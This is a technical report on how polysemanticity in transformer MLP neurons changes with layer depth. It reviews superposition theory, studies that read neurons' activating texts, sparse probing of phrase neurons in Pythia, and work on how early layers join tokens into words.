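# How Polysemanticity in MLP Neurons Changes with Layer Depth in Transformer Language Models

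## What is a polysemantic neuron, and what would it mean for polysemanticity to change with depth?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Language models contain many such neurons, which complicate mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by working out what its parts do. If a neuron responds to three different things, knowing that it is active doesn't show which of them activated it. Neurons near a language model's input appear to be more polysemantic than neurons in the middle, and on some accounts polysemanticity rises again near the output.

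### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Both parts take their input from the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position, and add their output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

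Write h for the residual stream at one position. The MLP replaces it with

h + W_out σ(W_in h + b)

Here W_in and W_out are matrices and b is a vector of biases, all of which the model learns in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is GeLU, which lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and squashes most negative ones to about zero. (Real models also normalise h first and add a second bias at the end. Neither matters for what follows.)

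In this report, a neuron is one coordinate of the vector σ(W_in h + b). The activation of neuron i is found by multiplying h by row i of W_in, adding the i-th bias and applying σ. The neuron then adds column i of W_out to the stream, scaled by its activation. Some researchers call the row a key and the column a value. Others use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the model, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for these post-nonlinearity coordinates. A model with 70 million parameters has about 12,000 of them, and one with 6.9 billion has about 524,000.

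### Features, and what counts as unrelated

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "the last two words are *social security*". A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron activates for only one.

These definitions depend on the word "feature", which Gurnee and colleagues note has no agreed definition in the field. They take a feature to be a property that most humans would recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions but do not firmly commit to any. The definition matters because the number of features a neuron has depends on how finely one divides them.

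A polysemantic neuron responds to features that no sensible description covers, such as dice and poetry. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to different things that share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery. They concede that "shared meaning" is a subjective test. Artificial data allows a clearer one. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if the input features are independent random variables that do not interact in the process that generates the data, a neuron that combines them is unambiguously polysemantic. Few features in real text meet these conditions.

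The judgement can also be wrong because the human reader doesn't know enough. A comment under the LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic, although it tracks a single quantity that the researcher has no name for.

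### Polysemanticity and superposition are different things

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions (or neurons). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition, which requires that every feature's direction overlaps with that of some other feature and that a single decoder can still recover all the features to a stated accuracy. Superposition is a hypothesis about why we observe polysemanticity in neurons.

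A layer that responds to more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons. If 1,000 neurons respond to 10,000 features, for example, they must on average respond to more than one each. But neurons can also look polysemantic when a layer has no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features, each with its own coordinate. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes both coordinates respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. The two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers the original arrangement exactly. The rotation produces a *distributed representation*, in which each feature corresponds to a combination of several neurons rather than a single one.

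Superposition also doesn't require distributed representations. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each carry one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they represent 200 features, and every neuron is polysemantic, but each feature occupies only one neuron. Later layers could tell which of a neuron's two features is active, because the residual stream can separately carry whether the text is code or fiction.

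Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. The LessWrong post gives the example of a small network that learns to multiply x by y. A natural solution is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and subtract an approximation of (x − y)²/4. Someone who varied one input at a time would find neurons that respond to both x and y and might call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network isn't short of neurons. One could equally say that x + y is the real feature. Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-authors on models with enough neurons for every feature, where random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and regularisation or noise kept them there.

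According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained language model. Superposition is the most popular explanation, and probably a good one, but a layer full of polysemantic neurons does not necessarily hold more features than neurons. Showing that it does requires counting features across the whole layer, which is much harder than finding a single neuron that responds to both dice and poetry.

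### Why expect features to line up with neurons at all?

If a rotation can make any neuron polysemantic, polysemanticity may seem like the natural default. This is roughly right for the residual stream, because the architecture gives no individual coordinate of the stream a meaning of its own. If we apply an invertible matrix to the stream and its inverse to every matrix that reads from it, the coordinates change completely but, normalisation aside, the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

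Rotating the coordinates of the MLP's hidden layer changes the computation, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes are therefore special in a way that the axes of the stream are not. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a *privileged basis*.

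An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. If two features share a neuron, they also share its nonlinearity, so the presence of one changes how the neuron responds to the other. Giving each feature its own neuron would avoid this interference. Gurnee and colleagues provide some direct evidence that alignment with neurons matters in practice. They found that the 50 most predictive neurons in a model's MLP layers detected compound words better than the 50 most predictive directions in a randomly chosen basis.

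Still, a privileged basis only encourages features to align with neurons, and a large enough gain from packing in extra features can outweigh that. The contrast with the residual stream is also less clear in trained models than in theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual stream coordinates carry special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

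### Storing features and computing them

Superposition in the residual stream concerns storage, because earlier layers have already computed the features and the stream has to hold them until a later component uses them. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1 and each on with probability p, share the single number f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one in ten thousand. This kind of error, where one feature's activity disturbs the reading of another, is called interference. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because a linear one never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

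This is why rarity matters so much in the theory. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), sharing works when there are far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

Superposition among MLP neurons involves computation, because the neurons are supposed to produce features that were not there before. A construction by Hänni and co-authors, which Shi and colleagues review, shows how this could work. In it, a layer has to compute "A and B" for every pair from a large set of yes-or-no inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. The average over the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether both are on. Each of those neurons also fires for many other pairs, but if few inputs are on at any time, these extra firings usually add little to the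 average. Every neuron in such a layer is highly polysemantic, and the layer computes far more features than it has neurons.

Computing features requires a wider network than storing them, at least in the cases that theorists have solved. The survey also includes a result by Adler and Shavit on certain families of AND tasks under fixed depth and precision. A layer of width m can store a number of sparse yes-or-no features that grows exponentially with m, but a network of that width can compute only about m²/log m of them if it must be able to handle every task in the family. None of this shows that training finds such circuits in a language model, but it does mean that we can't tell from a crowded residual stream whether the neurons that read from it are polysemantic, because a neuron can pick out a single feature from a stream that holds thousands.

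### Depth, and a complication with layer 0

Models differ in how many layers they have, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the model's total layers. For example, the first quarter of the network is six layers in a 24-layer model and nine in a 36-layer one. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research. These models have between 6 and 36 layers, and a larger model does not always have more layers than a smaller one. The 410-million-parameter model has 24, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16.

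Comparing models by relative depth assumes that a deeper model stretches the same sequence of stages in proportion to its number of layers, which may not be true. If joining word pieces into words takes two or three layers in any model, that stage would fill a third to half of a 6-layer network but less than a tenth of a 36-layer one. Curves plotted against relative depth would then differ even if both models went through the same stages.

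Pythia also has an architectural quirk that matters for its first layer. In the original transformer design, attention runs first and the MLP works on the result. Pythia runs the two side by side, a design that Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, write as

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

where x is the incoming stream, FF is the MLP and LN₁ and LN₂ are normalisation steps. They chose it for speed. The consequence is that the MLP of a layer gets nothing from that same layer's attention. At layer 0 no attention output has reached the stream yet, and position information enters only inside attention, so the input to the MLP is the embedding of the current token and nothing else. A layer 0 neuron in Pythia therefore cannot tell "security" after "social" from "security" after "national". The earliest neurons that can respond to a two-word phrase are in layer 1. In a model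 that runs attention first, they can already appear in layer 0, so "the first layer" does not mean the same thing in every model.

### The account to test

In the common account, early layers pack many features, mostly particular words and phrases, into shared neurons, middle layers contain more neurons that each represent one feature, and late layers mix features again. The claims about early and middle layers come largely from Gurnee and colleagues, who found early neurons that respond to many unrelated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) and middle-layer neurons that seem to respond only to one kind of text, such as French. They also argue from weight statistics that the first 25% of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. Because that comparison groups late layers with middle ones, the claim that late layers mix features again needs separate evidence.

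People often cite a different pattern in support of the account. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and colleagues) describes early neurons that assemble tokens into words and phrases ("de-tokenize"), middle neurons that represent more abstract ideas, and late neurons that turn words back into tokens ("re-tokenize"). One middle neuron responds to numbers only when they count people. One neuron in the last layer fires on the token "st" and raises the probability of "rag", as part of writing "stragglers". The paper presents this sketch as very preliminary, and it comes from informal exploration of models with an unusual activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

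But even if the sketch is right, it describes how abstract a neuron's features are, while polysemanticity is about how many features a neuron has. These can vary independently. The "stragglers" neuron, as described, responds to a single concrete feature. The imaginary neuron for Python and romance novels responds to two abstract properties of whole texts. A model's features could go from concrete to abstract and back to concrete across its layers without any change in the number of features per neuron.

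The two are also easy to confuse in measurement. Elhage and colleagues had human evaluators spend a minute or two on each neuron and mark whether a single idea explained most of its strongest activations. About 60% of neurons passed in their modified models of up to 40 layers, compared with 42% in the 64-layer one. They don't know why, but one possibility they suggest is that the larger model's neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which are hard to identify in a quick look. If so, the lower figure reflects harder features, not more features per neuron. The result can also depend on whether one counts words or meanings. A neuron that fires for "bank" beside a river and for "bank" with a vault looks polysemantic if one counts meanings, but monosemantic if its feature is simply the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses sentence pairs that share a word, a sense, both or neither,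 which makes it possible to separate neurons that track spelling from neurons that track meaning.

"How many features" is also ambiguous because layers with the same average can distribute features differently. Suppose one layer of 1,000 neurons has 100 neurons with one feature each and 900 with ten, while another has 900 neurons with nine features each and 100 with ten. Both layers average 9.1 features per neuron, but only the first has any neurons dedicated to a single feature. The claim that middle layers contain single-feature neurons is therefore separate from the claim that they are less polysemantic on average. A handful of neurons that respond only to French or only to Python would establish the first claim without showing whether the second is true.

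## What did human readers find in feed-forward neurons at each layer?

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to read the texts that activate it most strongly. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in all 16 layers of a language model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the oldest of the studies behind the common account. They found mostly word and phrase patterns in the lower layers and more patterns of topic and meaning in the upper ones. They were not trying to measure polysemanticity, and most of their results provide only indirect evidence about it.

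### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Geva and colleagues begin by rewriting the MLP as a kind of lookup. Leave out the biases, and let x be the normalised residual stream at one position, written as a row. Then the layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where K is W_in, V is the transpose of W_out and f is σ. Row i of K is neuron i's key kᵢ, and row i of V is its value vᵢ, so the output is a sum of values, each scaled by its neuron's activation:

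FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

This is almost the formula for a neural memory, an earlier design by Sukhbaatar and co-authors that stores pairs of keys and values and returns a blend of the values whose keys best match the input:

MN(x) = Σᵢ p(kᵢ | x) vᵢ, with p(kᵢ | x) = exp(x·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(x·kⱼ)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the values. The memory uses a softmax, which turns the dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. A feed-forward layer with ReLU keeps positive dot products as they are and sets the rest to zero. Its weights need not sum to 1, which is why the layer is called an *unnormalised* key-value memory.

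Suppose three keys have dot products of 2, 1 and −1 with the input. The softmax weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while the ReLU weights are 2, 1 and 0. If we add a fourth key with a dot product of 3, the first softmax weight drops to 0.24, but the first ReLU weight stays at 2. Each neuron's activation in a feed-forward layer therefore depends on its own key and not on the other keys, so it is reasonable to study neurons one at a time.

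The lack of a softmax may also encourage polysemanticity. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports a hypothesis from 2025 that less precise retrieval leads a memory to store unrelated facts under the same keys. Softmax retrieval is precise because it uses an exponential, so raising a dot product by 1 multiplies the weight by about 2.7 and the best match dominates. With ReLU, a match with half the dot product still gets half the weight. If this hypothesis is right, it helps explain why feed-forward neurons are polysemantic at all, but not why early neurons would be more polysemantic than middle ones, since a model normally uses the same activation function in every layer.

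The lookup picture leaves out that a key multiplies the residual stream, not the text, and that by layer 16 the stream contains the results of 15 earlier layers. A neuron that responds to television shows may only be reading a direction that earlier layers computed. *MemoryLLM* (2026) objects to key-value analyses partly because the keys act on context-dependent activations, so researchers have to search through large amounts of text for examples and infer from them what each key responds to.

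### What the annotators found

The model was a 247-million-parameter transformer by Baevski and Auli, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. It has 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 65,536 in total. Attention runs before the MLP, so, unlike in Pythia, even a neuron in the first layer can respond to a phrase of several words.

Geva and colleagues chose 10 random neurons from each layer, 160 in all, and computed their activations on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron, they gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activation to one annotator, a graduate student in natural language processing. The annotator looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, described each pattern, and labelled it "shallow", such as a recurring n-gram, or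 "semantic", such as a recurring topic. A prefix could contain several patterns.

The study required a pattern to appear in three prefixes on the grounds that it would be unlikely to recur that often by chance. This reasoning is convincing for a rare word, but less so for a loose pattern like "ends with a preposition", which would often turn up three times in 25 random prefixes. Because only one person read each neuron's prefixes, we also can't tell from the study how often two readers would have found the same patterns.

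The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of these patterns. In layer 1, for example, one neuron's prefixes ended with the word "substitutes". A layer 6 neuron's prefixes were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases". In layer 13, a neuron responded to text that ended partway through a range of times, such as opening hours. One in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, with no word in common.

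Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 of the 16-layer model, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. Gurnee and colleagues separate early from later layers at an earlier point, 25% of depth, which would fall after layer 4 in this model. The "lower" layers here therefore include both the early layers of the common account and a good part of its middle layers.

The sample in each layer is also small. If exactly half of a layer's neurons had mainly semantic patterns, a random sample of ten would usually contain three to seven such neurons. The broad contrast between the two halves of the model is therefore more reliable than any difference between neighbouring layers.

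Geva and colleagues supported the contrast with a larger test that needed no annotators. They took 1,600 random neurons, 100 per layer, and removed the first token, the last token or a random token from the 50 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Removing the last token affected the activation more than removing the first, but this effect was weaker in the upper layers. We would expect this if neurons in lower layers depend on the word at the end of the prefix and neurons in upper layers depend on the wider context.

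The test doesn't distinguish monosemantic neurons from polysemantic ones. Removing the last word would deactivate a neuron that responds to prefixes ending in any of ten unrelated words, just as it would deactivate a neuron that responds to only one. A neuron that responds to several unrelated topics could stay active, because the rest of the prefix still reveals the topic.

Geva and colleagues also ran 4,000 random prefixes from held-out text through the model and found that a typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. The share falls towards layer 10, where semantic patterns overtake shallow ones. This could mean that neurons there have fewer features each, or that their features are rarer. A neuron with ten features that each occur at 1% of token positions is active about as often as a neuron with one feature that occurs at 10% of them.

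### What the neurons write

The annotations concern the keys. To study the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by E, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and applied a softmax:

pᵢ = softmax(vᵢE)

This gives the prediction the model would make if the final stream contained only the value of neuron i. The probabilities mean little, because the neuron scales its value by a different activation each time, but the ranking of the tokens is the same for any positive activation.

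They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that actually came next after the neuron's strongest prefix. Through layer 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly to 3.5%, which is only about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons but almost 9,000 times the chance rate. A token picked at random from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time. On a less strict measure, the token that came next also tends to rank higher in the value's list in higher layers.

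For some individual neurons, the value's top token matches the next word far more often. One value in layer 15 has the top token "part", which was the next word after 92% of its neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. For a layer 12 neuron whose top token is "jail", the figure was 4%. Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 had a top token that matched the next token for at least one of their neuron's 50 strongest prefixes.

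Neurons in lower layers may still write something coherent despite the near-zero agreement there, because their values may use directions that only later layers can interpret. Multiplying such values by the output matrix would produce meaningless rankings. Comparing a neuron's key directly with its value avoids this problem. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) made this comparison in 12 models and found that early-middle layers contain mainly neurons that strengthen the direction they detect, whereas neurons that weaken it are more common in later layers.

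Each neuron has only one value vector, so a polysemantic neuron that responds to both dice and poetry adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream in either case. But a coherent output doesn't imply a single input feature. A neuron that promotes the word "part" could respond to "in large", "for the most" and "took", three different inputs that lead to the same prediction. Whether such a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on whether one judges it by its inputs or its output.

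A single neuron also rarely determines what a layer predicts. In every layer, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from the top token of every one of its neurons for at least 68% of the 4,000 held-out prefixes. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". A polysemantic neuron might do little harm, since each sum includes hundreds of values and the other neurons could outweigh whatever part of its output doesn't fit the current text, but Geva and colleagues did not test this.

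### Are 3.6 patterns the same as 3.6 features?

Annotators identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, but they only had to list the patterns and label them shallow or semantic. They did not have to judge whether a neuron's patterns were related. The average would directly measure polysemanticity only if every pattern were a separate, unrelated feature.

The paper prints all 25 prefixes for only one neuron, which is in layer 5. The annotator found a shallow pattern, "ends with the word *press*", and a semantic one about the press and news. Of the 25 prefixes, 21 end in "press". Four are about news, and three of those also end in "press". The word has several meanings in these prefixes, including pushing a button, journalists and a wrestling move. Like the "bank" neuron, this one is nearly monosemantic if one counts words but polysemantic if one counts meanings. The annotator's two patterns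 match neither count, because they overlap and the shallow one groups the button with the wrestling move.

Two of the three prefixes that fit neither pattern end in the word "switched". This could be a second, unrelated feature of the neuron, or a coincidence. Either way, two prefixes are too few to count as a pattern under the rule of three.

The scheme can also miss features, and it misses more of them in neurons that have many. With 25 prefixes and a minimum of three per pattern, a neuron can have at most eight patterns that don't overlap. If a neuron responded equally strongly to 25 unrelated phrases, and each supplied one of the top prefixes, the annotator would find no pattern. Each of the 160 neurons had at least one pattern, but 20% to 35% of the prefixes matched none, which is five to nine per neuron on average. Some of these may belong to features that appeared only once or twice.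 Features that activate a neuron more weakly may not reach the top 25.

The true number of unrelated features per neuron could therefore be lower or higher than 3.6. Geva and colleagues also give this figure only as an average over the whole sample, not for each layer, so even if we took patterns to be features, we couldn't tell whether the number rises or falls with depth. We can't tell from the shallow and semantic labels either, because they sort patterns by how abstract they are, not neurons by how many features they have.

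### Later attempts to read neurons

More recent work suggests that neurons are less readable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary feed-forward neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features. One author read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 random neurons in layer 13 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. Six neurons responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, eight responded to concepts, and 36 showed no clear pattern.

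This is far below the older study's result of at least one pattern in every neuron, but the annotation tasks differed. Under the rule of three, an annotator could count a pattern that appeared in only three of a neuron's 25 prefixes, and could list several unrelated patterns for the same neuron. The reader of the Gemma neurons had to place each one in a single category. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things would therefore do well in the older study but might count as uninterpretable in the newer one. The models and training texts also differ, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap comes from the procedure.

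The 36 unclear neurons may not all be polysemantic. Ye and colleagues examined 50 sparse autoencoder features in the same way and found 35 of them unclear too, although sparse autoencoders are meant to separate mixed features. Either the autoencoder often fails at this, or many features have patterns that a person can't spot in ten texts.

Ye and colleagues also ran automatic tests on all layers of five models using RAVEL, a benchmark that checks whether one can edit a single attribute of something (the capital of Japan, say) without changing its other attributes (its continent). Edits in later layers tended to leave the other attributes unchanged more often. Ye and colleagues see a parallel with the semantic patterns that Geva and colleagues found in upper layers. The result could also suggest that later neurons mix fewer attributes, but it is weak evidence for this because an edit that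 does nothing also leaves every other attribute unchanged. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, edits to the neurons changed the target attribute only about 1% of the time.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) comes closest to counting patterns by layer. For each neuron, the method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the neuron's activations and groups them into five clusters by similarity of content. A language model, rather than a human reader, then describes what the passages that activate the neuron most strongly in each cluster have in common. The neuron's score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, and a low score means the neuron responds to dissimilar things.

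The study applied this to 20 neurons in each of layers 0, 20 and 40 of GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and layers 0, 20 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). The scores varied a lot between neurons and showed no consistent trend with depth. This is some evidence against the common account, which predicts that layer 0 will look clearly more polysemantic than layer 20.

How much the PRISM result counts as evidence depends on whether the method can detect the kind of polysemanticity that the account describes. PRISM always makes five clusters, so it measures how different a neuron's patterns are, not how many it has. It also ranks passages of up to 512 tokens by their average activation. A neuron that fires on a few rare two-word phrases is inactive for nearly all of such a passage, so its top-ranked passages may not be the ones that contain those phrases. According to the account, most of these neurons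 should be in early layers. In Llama, the five descriptions of a neuron were often about as dissimilar as five descriptions picked at random, in all three layers, so a difference between layers would have been hard to detect.

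## What do neurons in the early layers respond to?

Sparse probing starts with a feature and searches for neurons that detect it, whereas human annotators start with a neuron and look for the features it responds to. Using sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in the early layers of Pythia that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security". The same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, which is the main direct evidence that early neurons are polysemantic. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about another family of models. They found early neurons that respond to a single word, and many others that never activate.

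### How sparse probing works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a text has some feature from a model's internal activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons from one layer. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron is enough to predict which texts in the test data have the feature.

The first step is to collect texts and label each one by whether it contains the feature. The choice of texts without the feature strongly affects what the probe can show. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the other texts contain only random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will do almost as well as one that responds to politicians. The researcher then runs the model on every text and records the activation of each neuron in the layer.

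The next step is to choose the k neurons. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which gives about 92 billion possible sets of three, too many to try them all. The simplest shortcut, the mean difference, takes each neuron's average activation on texts with the feature, subtracts its average on texts without it, and keeps the k neurons with the largest results. Adaptive thresholding fits a classifier to many neurons at once, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats until k are left. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k and can prove that no other set does better on the training data. It is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues limited it to 50 candidate neurons and one minute per probe.

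Finally, a logistic regression gives each chosen neuron a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the feature is present. The researcher tests it on texts that it wasn't trained on and counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose neuron A has an average activation of 2.0 on texts that end in "social security" and 0.3 on other texts, neuron B has averages of 1.5 and 1.4, and neuron C has averages of 0.9 and 0.1. The mean differences are 1.7, 0.1 and 0.8, so a probe with k = 1 uses A and a probe with k = 2 uses A and C. Now suppose the probe flags 190 of the 200 test texts with the phrase and 40 of the 800 without it. Its precision is 190/230 = 0.83, its recall is 190/200 = 0.95, and its F1 is 0.88.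 F1 is more informative than accuracy here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time but have a recall of zero.

In practice, the choice of method matters little. Averaged over all the features and models in the study, one neuron chosen by mean difference had an F1 score of 0.832, and one chosen by optimal sparse probing had 0.831. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.902. One neuron picked at random had a score of 0.573.

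A high F1 doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because the test set contains far more examples of the feature than ordinary text does. The invented probe flags 5% of the texts without the phrase. If it also flagged 5% of positions in ordinary text, and the phrase occurred once in 100,000 tokens, then a million tokens would contain about 10 real cases and produce about 50,000 false positives. Gurnee and colleagues describe a real example. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section titles.

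### Two-word phrases in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to 21 compound words in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in their data and dropped those where one word made the other easy to guess. From the rest, they hand-picked the ones that mean something different from their separate words, such as "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room".

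For each two-word compound, such as "social security", the dataset has 2,000 short texts that end in the compound, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word ("social media"), and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word ("national security"). The probe uses activations at the last token. A neuron can distinguish "social security" from "social media" by the last word alone, so texts like "national security" are the harder test. A neuron that simply detected "security" would fire on all 2,000 positives and all 4,000 of these negatives, for an F1 of only 0.5. These negatives also guard against a confound that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* examines, in which two texts activate the same neurons only because they share a word.

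For each compound, many individual neurons separated the positives from the negatives almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also activated for a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant").

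The same neuron shows that the strongest activations can be misleading. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* (beauty). A reader who saw only those 20 examples would probably conclude that the neuron detects a piece of a German word.

Probing may select unusual neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues also show that neuron 0 in layer 1 responds to unrelated n-grams in all seven models. A neuron's number is arbitrary, so this is close to a random choice, though it covers only one neuron per model. They did not count how many n-grams a typical neuron responds to or compare that count between layers. Instead, they base their claim that early layers use more superposition than later ones on the sizes of weights and biases.

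### How polysemantic neurons can identify a phrase

Several neurons that each respond to dozens of phrases can together identify a phrase that none of them could identify alone. Gurnee and colleagues show this with three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly don't respond to either word without the other. Each also responds to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly than to "social security". But these other inputs mostly differ between neurons, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

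These invented activations show why adding helps:

| Text ends in | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| high school | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| cell lines | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Each neuron is more active for some other phrase than for "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron would isolate that phrase. But a threshold of 7 on the sum of their activations identifies "social security" every time.

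A later layer could compute such a sum from the residual stream, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that later layers do this. They chose the three neurons because they knew which phrase they were looking for, and they acknowledge that probing gives little evidence about cause and effect.

One experiment tested whether phrase features align with individual neurons by comparing neurons with random directions. For layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the 100 neurons with the largest mean difference and kept the best 50. They then multiplied the activations by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate mixed all the neurons in the layer, and repeated the procedure on these coordinates, averaging the results over five random matrices. The real neurons had higher F1 scores than the random directions. Usually between one and five neurons stood out,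 but the rest of the 50 still scored well.

This is good evidence that neurons partially align with features, but it doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons. A layer with one phrase per neuron would also do better than random mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there are more features because text contains far more phrases and names than a model has neurons. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it has probably learned of more people than that. The argument is plausible but isn't based on a count of the layer's features. The control also covers only early layers, so it can't show whether neurons in the middle of the model align better or worse with features.

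### Joining tokens into words

Gurnee and colleagues interpret phrase neurons as part of *detokenization*, a process described by Elhage and colleagues in which early layers join tokens into words and phrases. This is needed because tokenizers don't always give a word or phrase its own token. Pythia's tokenizer has a single token for "Harvard" after a space but splits it into "Har" and "vard" without one, and the model has to treat both as the same university. It also has to treat "social security" as a government programme, although no single token stands for it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers build a "pseudo-vocabulary" of these words and phrases, which could be far larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

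An MLP processes each position separately, so attention must first bring in information from the earlier token. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of this in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, without running the model on any text. They split the score that determines how strongly one token attends to another into six terms. One term depends only on the identities of the two tokens. In one of the layer's 12 attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own scores), this term is highest for "tarian" when the earlier token is "Liber", as in "Libertarian". Two other terms depend only on position and favour nearby tokens. Together, the three terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

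Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the process by intervening in running models. They artificially split single-token words and measured how closely the final piece's residual stream near the end of the model matched that of the unsplit word. In Llama 2 7B, splitting "poor" into "po" + "or" gives a cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean the same direction), while splitting "error" into "err" + "or" gives 0.48.

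They then copied activations from successful splits into failed ones. When two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 moved the failed word 53% of the way to the successful word's representation. When two words shared their first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the MLP output of layer 1 also moved the failed word 53% of the way. So attention supplies information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

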